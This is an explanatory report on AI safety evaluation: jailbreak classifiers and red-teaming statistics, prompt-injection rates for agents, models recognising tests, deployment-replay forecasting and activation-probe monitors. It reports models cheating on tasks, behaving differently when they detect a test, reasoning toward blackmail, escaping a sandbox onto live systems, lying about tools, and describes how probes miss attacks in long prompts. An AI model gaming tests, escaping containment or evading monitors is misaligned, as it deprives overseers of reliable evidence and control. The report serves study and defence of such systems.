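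Programs that need little computing power break image defences far better than people can, which made a standard test such as AutoAttack possible, but people are still better than programs at attacking language models. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. An automated attack's failure to break a chatbot is therefore only weak evidence that the chatbot is secure, and developers have to pay skilled people to try to break it.

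These results show that a determined attacker can break the defences, but not how often ordinary attackers would succeed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed a large amount of computing, and when attacking filters they could see each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service would normally hide. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. Even if some attack always exists, a developer can reasonably ask how much time and skill it requires.

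### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to make jailbreaks slow and difficult to find. They were not among the twelve defences, and they cover a narrower subject, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

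A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every category. Other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise these texts, so the classifiers learn from many versions of the same content. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new training data. The permitted categories teach the classifiers not to block everything that mentions chemistry.

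The 2025 system has two classifiers. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the chatbot writes it. At every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the questions in a subject. They focused on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model treats the steps as independent, which probably makes the safeguards look better than they are, since a method that works for one step is likely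 to work for similar ones.

The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. None of the reported methods got the chatbot to answer all ten test questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model. One seemed to, but only because a programming error let the chatbot continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer, an error that testing the classifier alone would have missed.

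However, the prototype refused about 44% of normal traffic, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computation, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. In automated tests about chemical weapons, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%, and it raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The human testers had not attacked this version, so the evidence that it is robust is much weaker than the evidence for the prototype.

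### A cheap screen and a costlier second check

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results from a later test of a practical version of the 2025 design. Attackers made 695,000 queries and found 13 high-risk jailbreaks, each of which got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions. Four of the 13 got it to answer all eight, with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and these four took an average of 27 hours to find.

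Getting past a filter can make the chatbot less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two kinds of jailbreak on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive bad advice, but the large difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that someone could find one that lowers accuracy less.

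Anthropic first switched to a single classifier that reads the request and the answer together, because the meaning of an answer can depend on the question. This halved the number of high-risk jailbreaks per query but used 50% more computing. To reduce the computing needed, Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages. In the final version, a probe on the chatbot's activations screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, a modified copy of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

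The probe costs almost nothing because the chatbot has already computed the activations. For one open model of 27 billion parameters, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate model of 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe can afford many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything by itself. For the exchanges it passes on, the system combines both scores:

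final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.25, and the user gets the answer. If the classifier gives −1 instead, the score is 0.65, and the system blocks the exchange. Combining a probe with a classifier works better than combining two separate classifiers, because a probe and a classifier share fewer mistakes than two classifiers do.

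The three main versions compare as follows:

| | 2025 prototype | 2025 cheaper version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacks | about 4,720 hours | none | about 1,736 hours |
| Result | no universal jailbreak | under 5% of automated attacks succeeded | one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, none universal |
| Refusals of normal traffic | about 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
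| Computing | classifiers built from the same model as the chatbot | 23.7% more than the chatbot alone | 3.5% of the classifier cost of the previous generation |

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and includes any correct refusals. But most people never ask a chatbot about chemistry or biology, so an average over all traffic hides the effect on those who do. If 1% of requests concerned chemistry and all the refusals were among them, the system would refuse 5% of chemistry requests. Both teams found more false alarms on scientific questions, Sharma and colleagues with their version that uses less compute and Cunningham and colleagues with the probe.

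### What red-teaming hours prove

Kalra and Paddock's formula for self-driving cars, which puts an upper limit on the death rate after a given number of miles without a death, also applies to hours of testing without a jailbreak. These testers found no universal jailbreaks in 1,736 hours, so with 95% confidence the average rate at which they would find them is at most ln(20) / 1,736 ≈ 0.0017 per hour, or one per 580 hours. The prototype's 4,720 hours give a limit of one per 1,575 hours. Sharma and colleagues estimated those hours from usage logs and the testers' own reports, and if the true figure was 3,242, the low end of their 90% range, the limit is one per 1,080 hours.

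The limit is less reassuring for a product with many users. If a thousand people with the same skills each spend ten hours attacking the 2026 version, the result is compatible with them finding up to 17 universal jailbreaks. A single one would be enough to let others bypass the safeguards if the person who found it published it.

More importantly, λ depends on the testers' skills, tools and incentives. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers in the paid programme sent 569,000 queries to an intermediate two-stage version and found no universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme found several, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Nobody could have predicted this from the 569,000 queries alone. A red-teaming figure means little without a "threat model", the term Owotogbe and colleagues use for the assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do.

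The small number of jailbreaks also makes it hard to rank the systems. At the older system's rate of 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, testers would expect to find about 3.7 in 198,000 queries, but would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The 2026 version is probably more robust than the older one, but a single jailbreak is too little evidence to show by how much.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Such evaluations are still worth paying for, because a safeguard that withstands 1,700 hours of paid attacks has passed a much harder test than one that blocks a list of old jailbreaks. The hours also give a rough idea of how much time an attacker of similar ability would have to spend.

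### Results for the models of autumn 2026

Anthropic's recent models show how hard it is to set the threshold for blocking requests. A jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 prompted US export controls in June 2026, and the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". This is good evidence that it stops the known technique, but weak evidence that it would stop a new one. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because too many were false alarms.

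According to Anthropic, when Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A user whose harmless request is flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though from a less capable model. For Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin against cyberattacks and accepted that the classifiers would still block some harmless work. It had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again describes one model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions.

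OpenAI also uses several layers of safeguards: the model's own refusals, separate classifiers, and later detection of misuse. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the model's own refusals, so the other layers may stop some of the remaining 8.5%.

Prompt injection remains a greater weakness for agents than for ordinary chat. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) had described the same pattern for the previous generation. Attackers can try repeatedly. If each indirect attack had an independent 2.87% chance of success, 24 attempts would give even odds of at least one success, and 100 would give about 95%. In practice the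 attempts are not independent. A few attacks may account for most of the failures, and an attacker who finds one could succeed nearly every time.

Outside researchers continue to find such attacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four teams broke AI agents within ten days in July, including Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests agents on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has an interest in showing that agents are vulnerable, but if its claim is right, a perfect score for this model on any other benchmark shows only that the benchmark's attacks were too weak.

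Claude Code's auto mode replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the mode against prompt injection. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and no attack succeeded. If all 720 runs were independent, the success rate for attacks drawn from the same source would be below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. If the ten runs of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the firm effectively had only 72 independent results, and the limit rises to about 4%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for this system, and it succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

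## Simulated deployments and models that recognise tests, 2023 to 2026

An agent can also do damage when nobody attacks it. Suppose the bank tells one to clear out old loan applications, and it deletes 400 records, 30 of which belong to people still waiting for an answer. The developer wants to find such mistakes before the agent can reach the real database. Building a working copy of every database, mailbox and payment system takes a lot of programming, so researchers have language models imitate the tools, and often the users, instead.

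### Language models as tools and users

ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023), needs only a written description of each tool's inputs and outputs. For each test, the researchers add a user's request, which often leaves out something the agent should ask about. When the agent calls a tool, a second language model uses the description and the earlier steps to write a plausible output, so no real records change. Another model then reads the whole transcript and grades how risky the agent's actions were.

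Ruan and colleagues asked people to check the failures ToolEmu found, and the reviewers judged that 68.8% could really have happened. The rest, nearly a third, were false alarms, so a developer has to read the transcripts as well as count the failures.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, simulates the user too. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as "find out whether the model would hide a mistake from its employer". An auditing model turns this into a scenario by writing instructions for the model being tested, sending it messages as the user and making up the results of its tool calls. If the conversation reveals nothing useful, the auditing model can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model scores the finished transcript for deception, flattery and other faults.

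Anthropic's first trial showed one weakness of invented scenarios. Some models tried to report their employer even for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. They may have been responding to a familiar story pattern more than to any harm.

Anthropic writes on its alignment blog that how much a worrying audit transcript should change estimates of risk in deployment depends on whether a similar situation could arise in deployment and whether the model would behave the same way outside an audit. Comparisons between models also need care, because a lower failure rate may only mean that the auditor didn't find the version of the scenario that would have made that model fail.

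Simulated tools also keep an agent away from anything real, which tests on working computers may not do. 钛媒体 (TMTPost, 2026) reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI model under internal test broke out of its isolated environment and acted on the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A test environment therefore needs its own safeguards.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. A small calculation shows why it matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations, but in only 0.1% of those it takes for tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, the developer will measure a rate of

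0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%

which is less than a fifth of the true figure. More tests of the same kind would not correct this.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which ones came from tests. The transcripts ranged from simple chats to agents using tools, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models could often also identify what a test was for. But The Decoder notes that they tended to overestimate how often they were being tested, so they sometimes mistook real use for a test.

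Models' ability to recognise tests grows with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports on linear probes trained to distinguish tests from real use in 15 open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The probes' success rose with model size along a power law. This does not show that the models behave differently when they recognise a test.

Models have also begun to say when they think they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told a tester, "I think you're testing me", and made similar remarks in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but called the remarks an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, gives rates of 1% to 2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for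 some experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched the test computer for files with names like "grader.py". OpenAI found that o3 and later models came to reason more about oversight during the training that makes them more capable.

Counting the remarks models make about being tested gives only a lower limit on how often they recognise tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from the later GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise as many and mention them less often.

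### Taking the recognition away

To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, a developer can try to remove that recognition and run the test again. Hobbhahn reports that models did more covert harm when recognition was removed and less when it was added. A transcript of OpenAI's o3 shows the same effect in one case. Apollo Research asked o3 to grade a record of itself deliberately underperforming, and told it that an honest grade would stop its release. In some runs, o3 answered honestly only because it had worked out that it was in a test of its alignment.

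Researchers need white-box access to study whether a model recognises a test when it doesn't say so. Anthropic weakened Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of fake or suspicious situations, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Suppressing an internal "testing" direction in Claude Opus 4.6 moderately increased misaligned behaviour, according to the system card that Ivanov quotes. Apollo Research tested two early versions of Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found so much evaluation awareness that it could not properly assess the model's alignment.

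This is moderate evidence. Changing activations can disturb a model in ways unrelated to tests, so some of the extra misbehaviour may come from the interference itself. The effect on safety also varied between models in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, which describes steering several open reasoning models towards and away from test awareness.

Anthropic now reports a figure for recognition that it detects from the inside. An investigator with interpretability tools goes through each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the idea of a test to a particular choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the shares of transcripts that reached this score:

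| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The objection is a good one. If the model chose the safe option in all of the 43% and would have chosen it anyway, the audit's results stand. If it would otherwise have chosen the harmful one in half of them, the audit missed misbehaviour in more than a fifth of its transcripts. The percentages alone can't tell a reader which is closer to the truth.

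One outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2, the public form of Mythos 5.2, on a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when a line at the top of the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it casts doubt on Fable 5.2's score on the benchmark that the task came from, where it cheated in about 10% of runs overall, against about 30% for the next best model. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a flawed programming task that was not designed as a trap.

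### When tests make a model look worse

In 2026 it stopped being safe to assume that models behave better when they recognise a test, so developers could no longer treat test results as the best case. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes work by Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial. It chose unethical actions more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking exercise. In one case it reasoned that blackmailing a fictional employee was the puzzle's intended solution.

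In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) looked for the same effect at OpenAI by comparing tests with real use. They studied how agents on long tasks respond to a warning, restriction or other obstacle when the safe response may be to stop. All six models handled these situations less well in tests than in comparable real work. The gap was widest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose.

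They then changed what the models were told. Adding that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference, but stating the test's true objective raised success rates substantially, and stating a false one lowered them. This may also explain part of the Fable 5.2 result, since the added line mentioned a benchmark and that it measured behaviour. A developer therefore needs to know what a model thinks a test is measuring, as well as whether it noticed the test. A model that thinks it is solving a puzzle and one that thinks it is taking a safety exam have both noticed a test, but their results may be wrong in opposite directions.

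### Who is asking

Most test scenarios use invented people. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, working with the research organisation Transluce, examined whether models treat real people differently. They ran Claude through Claude Code, which can put the user's email address into the model's input. They used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known AI people, unknown people at the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. In tasks unrelated to the user, Claude predicted its own choices in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers, and handled requests near the limit of what is allowed.

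With well-known people in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said. It also gave slightly lower grades and reasoned more often. Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, its confidence fell by 5.0 points and it treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. With Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising AI, it treated such requests as suspicious 14 points more often. AI safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities and 8 of the 10 with the largest overall effects.

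Picking the most extreme of 280 people exaggerates the effect, because some of the extremes are due to chance. Zhong and colleagues therefore tested Askell's identity again on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of the models, significantly in 16, and rose significantly in none. When Zhong's team repeated the full comparison on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, safety researchers again took 8 of the top 10 places, but Askell ranked only 45th.

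The newest Claude and GPT models mentioned the user's identity in less than 3% of their reasoning traces, yet still shifted their answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had mentioned it in 30%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among the newer models, at 63%. None of the shifts was clearly harmful, but they mean that tests using made-up names can miss how a model treats particular people, and that the researchers who test models most closely may not see the behaviour that ordinary users get.

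### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, groups the company's methods into fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that the company's newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect. Small inconsistencies in a simulated tool's output can reveal the test. In September, OpenAI had already warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

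One way round the problem is to stop inventing scenarios and use real conversations. In June 2026 OpenAI described a method for this, deployment simulation, with full details from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed. Cut each one off after a user's message.
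2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies with an automated audit for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add anything new to the list of known misbehaviours, freeze the instructions for grading each kind, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same frozen measures to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

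The last step is unusual because most safety tests produce a score that nobody can later show to be wrong, whereas a forecast of 16 cases per 100,000 replies can be checked against the actual rate.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 11 categories of forbidden content, such as hate, and nine of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools. GPT-5 graded the replies. The sample left out business customers, programming agents, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts apply only to the rest of ChatGPT's traffic.

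When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations and far below the 98.9% to 100% for ordinary test transcripts. Many of its mistakes about real conversations involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. GPT-5.2's reasoning included statements that it was undergoing an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of transcripts from a set of tests for scheming. One test, about sabotaging safety research, accounts for most of that last figure, and eight of the set's 15 tests produced no such statements.

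The conditions of this comparison were favourable, however, because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice that those replies are not its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) points out that many safety studies also insert text into a model's earlier turns, and that a model able to recognise this could undermine their results.

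### Forecasts against outcomes

Before releasing a model, a developer first wants to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of forbidden content in a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

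The two methods differed in five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of the five were in the extremism category, where the difficult prompts had produced no failures from any model and so couldn't predict a direction. When small changes were included, the simulation's lead was much narrower, with 20 of 27 correct against 16 for the difficult prompts.

The forecasts of actual rates were less successful. Half were within a factor of about 1.5 of the real figure, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat the simple assumption that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one, but the forecasts did not. The simulation was better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average.

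The average comes from a scoring rule that penalises a forecast p, when the real rate turns out to be θ, by

−θ ln p − (1 − θ) ln(1 − p)

A lower penalty is better. For rates this small, the simulation's penalty minus that of the old rate b is very nearly

θ ln(b / p) − (b − p)

For lying about tools, in cases per 100,000 replies, this is 206.8 × ln(65.0 / 198.2) − (65.0 − 198.2) ≈ −97, a large win for the simulation. Some of the other categories went as follows:

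| Misbehaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Penalty compared with the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | −2 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | +14 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57 |
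| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +100 |

Over all 20 categories the differences add up to about +65. Without fabricated facts the total would be −35, and the simulation would have been closer overall. A few common behaviours therefore determine the total, which makes it weak evidence either way. Where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation came closer than the old rate in 8 of 11 categories. These large changes matter most for a release, though nobody knows beforehand which categories will have them.

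Calculator hacking is the more serious failure. The model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer than under GPT-5.2, but it became three times as common, about 21 times the forecast rate. A developer relying on the forecast would have thought the problem nearly solved.

OpenAI describes its GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered, but their timing also calls for some caution. The team registered a set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved its method and replaced the predictions on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. Nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes by then, so the new predictions were still blind. The original set did not beat the old rates either, and its advantage over the difficult prompts could have been chance (p = 0.13). The final version of that comparison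 gives p = 0.047, but only after the team corrected a mistake when it could already see the outcomes, and Williams and colleagues say the result should not count as confirmation.

The method has had one success at finding new problems. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit later run on a simulated release of that model showed that the method would have caught it before the real release. It was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knows of in these ChatGPT conversations. Success with one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence of how well the audit would find rarer or subtler ones.

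### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people talked to the new model about different things, or because the simulation did not run the model as the real service does. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and had it replay its own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. The total error is then a product:

forecast / actual = (forecast / own replay) × (own replay / actual)

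Suppose a behaviour occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies in deployment, but GPT-5.4 shows it 10 times per 100,000 when replaying its own conversations and 12 times when replaying GPT-5.2's. The first factor is 1.2 (12/10) and the second is one-third (10/30), so the forecast is 0.4 of the true rate. The change in conversations has a small effect, which offsets part of the much larger error caused by the way the simulation runs the model.

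The real errors followed this pattern. If the simulation had imitated the service perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live service, and says it has since fixed this. That is encouraging, because repairing software is easier than predicting what users will ask next. The accuracy of forecasts for a later model will show whether the fix worked.

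For a typical category, rates also varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, perhaps because OpenAI was changing the model's instructions during that time. Conversations from the last few weeks before a release may therefore give better forecasts than the longer history the team used.

### Replaying an agent's work

A chat reply depends only on the conversation so far, but a programming agent may make hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on files, networks and services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore followed ToolEmu in having a model, GPT-5.4, write the tools' replies, but gave it much more material to work from.

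The researchers took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a GPT-5.4 agent, and had the next model, GPT-5.5, redo the last part of each. The simulator could read the original session, so if GPT-5.5 repeated a command, it could return the same result, including any network failure. It could safely run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time. It could also search a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and had read-only access to some network services.

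To measure realism, the team showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending and asked which was real. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one half of the time. It picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had none of this help, and in 49.5% when it had all of it. When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions, it also misbehaved at rates close to those in the real sessions.

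These results are impressive for such a difficult setting. But GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so it may have missed flaws in its own simulations that a more capable model might notice. The original session also helps least when the new model does something the old one never tried, and developers most need to see those sessions.

### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations, but an outside auditor can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better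 in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either. For the misalignment categories, hiding it from the graders raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An auditor could therefore use WildChat to notice that one model fabricates facts far more often than another, but not to check a company's claim that a rate has fallen by a third. WildChat may also work less well for other companies' models, which OpenAI did not test, because all of its data comes from ChatGPT users.

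### What replay leaves out

A replay contains only what people asked the previous model. When a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, such as run a business's accounts for a week, people will begin to ask for it, and old conversations don't show how the model will handle those requests. A new tool or a change in the news can also alter the mix of requests. The forecasts for the GPT-5 series were as accurate as they were partly because each model resembled the one before.

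Simulations are also too small to measure rare catastrophes. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only a 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%, chance of including even one case. Across hundreds of millions of conversations, the same failure would happen dozens of times. Developers could oversample dangerous conversations and correct for it afterwards, as testers of self-driving cars do, but this works only if the old conversations contain the kind of situation that leads to the failure. Otherwise, developers still need deliberate attacks and invented scenarios, which models may recognise as tests.

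Replay also stops after one reply, or one stretch of an agent's work, so the user never responds. Williams and colleagues continued for several turns and saw no clear improvement, but that was a preliminary experiment with chats, where a bad reply usually does its damage at once. If an agent deletes 30 live applications, it changes what the bank's staff, its customers and the agent itself will do the next day. A simulator can invent the next day's events, but it has no record of a day that followed from that mistake.

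## Monitoring and auditing language models in use, 2025 to 2026

A replay contains no record of what follows an agent's mistake, so someone has to watch the agent while it works. A busy service produces far more text than people can read, so developers leave most of this work to monitors, which are programs, often AI models themselves, that examine another system's behaviour and raise alerts. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from the available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

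### What a monitor can read

When the bank's agent deletes live applications, a monitor could detect this from the agent's actions, chain of thought or activations. The actions include the command that deletes 400 records. The chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before acting, might include a plan to treat every application without a decision date as closed. People can't interpret the activations directly, but a probe could turn them into a score for something like careless deletion.

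Actions are the easiest to record, because the bank can log every command itself, whichever company built the model. But the command looks the same whether the applications are old or live, and the monitor has to stop the command before it runs.

The chain of thought can reveal the mistake earlier, but reading it takes more computation. If an agent writes 5,000 tokens of commands and 50,000 tokens of reasoning in a session, a monitor that reads both processes 11 times as much text as one that reads only the commands. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, warn that checking every exchange with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of a service. If the bank rents the model, it may not get the full reasoning.

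Probes on activations are far cheaper to run than language models doing the same job. Those that Kramár and colleagues built at Google DeepMind cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. But only someone who runs the monitored model can use a probe, and it gives a number without explaining it.

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperformed those that read only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A developer can therefore make monitoring easier by replacing a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can be equally capable, but the paper notes that it needs more computing overall. Asking the model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind its answers also improved monitoring.

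### From the laboratory to Gemini's traffic

Kramár and colleagues wanted a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard for any monitor to detect because a request to attack a program can closely resemble a request to defend it, and both resemble ordinary programming questions.

They trained the probes on short prompts, but real users can paste in whole collections of code. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the standard probe failed on them almost completely. It scores each token and takes the average. Suppose that each of the ten tokens in a harmful sentence scores 5, every other token scores −0.1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is

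(10 × 5 − 90 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.41

and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same sentence leaves the average at about −0.1, and the probe misses it.

Using the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a stray high score, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so about 59% of the time (1 − e^(−0.9)).

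The results of Kramár and colleagues show both failures:

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe: average with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe: highest scores (one version) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Probe: highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
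| Probe: learned weights, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

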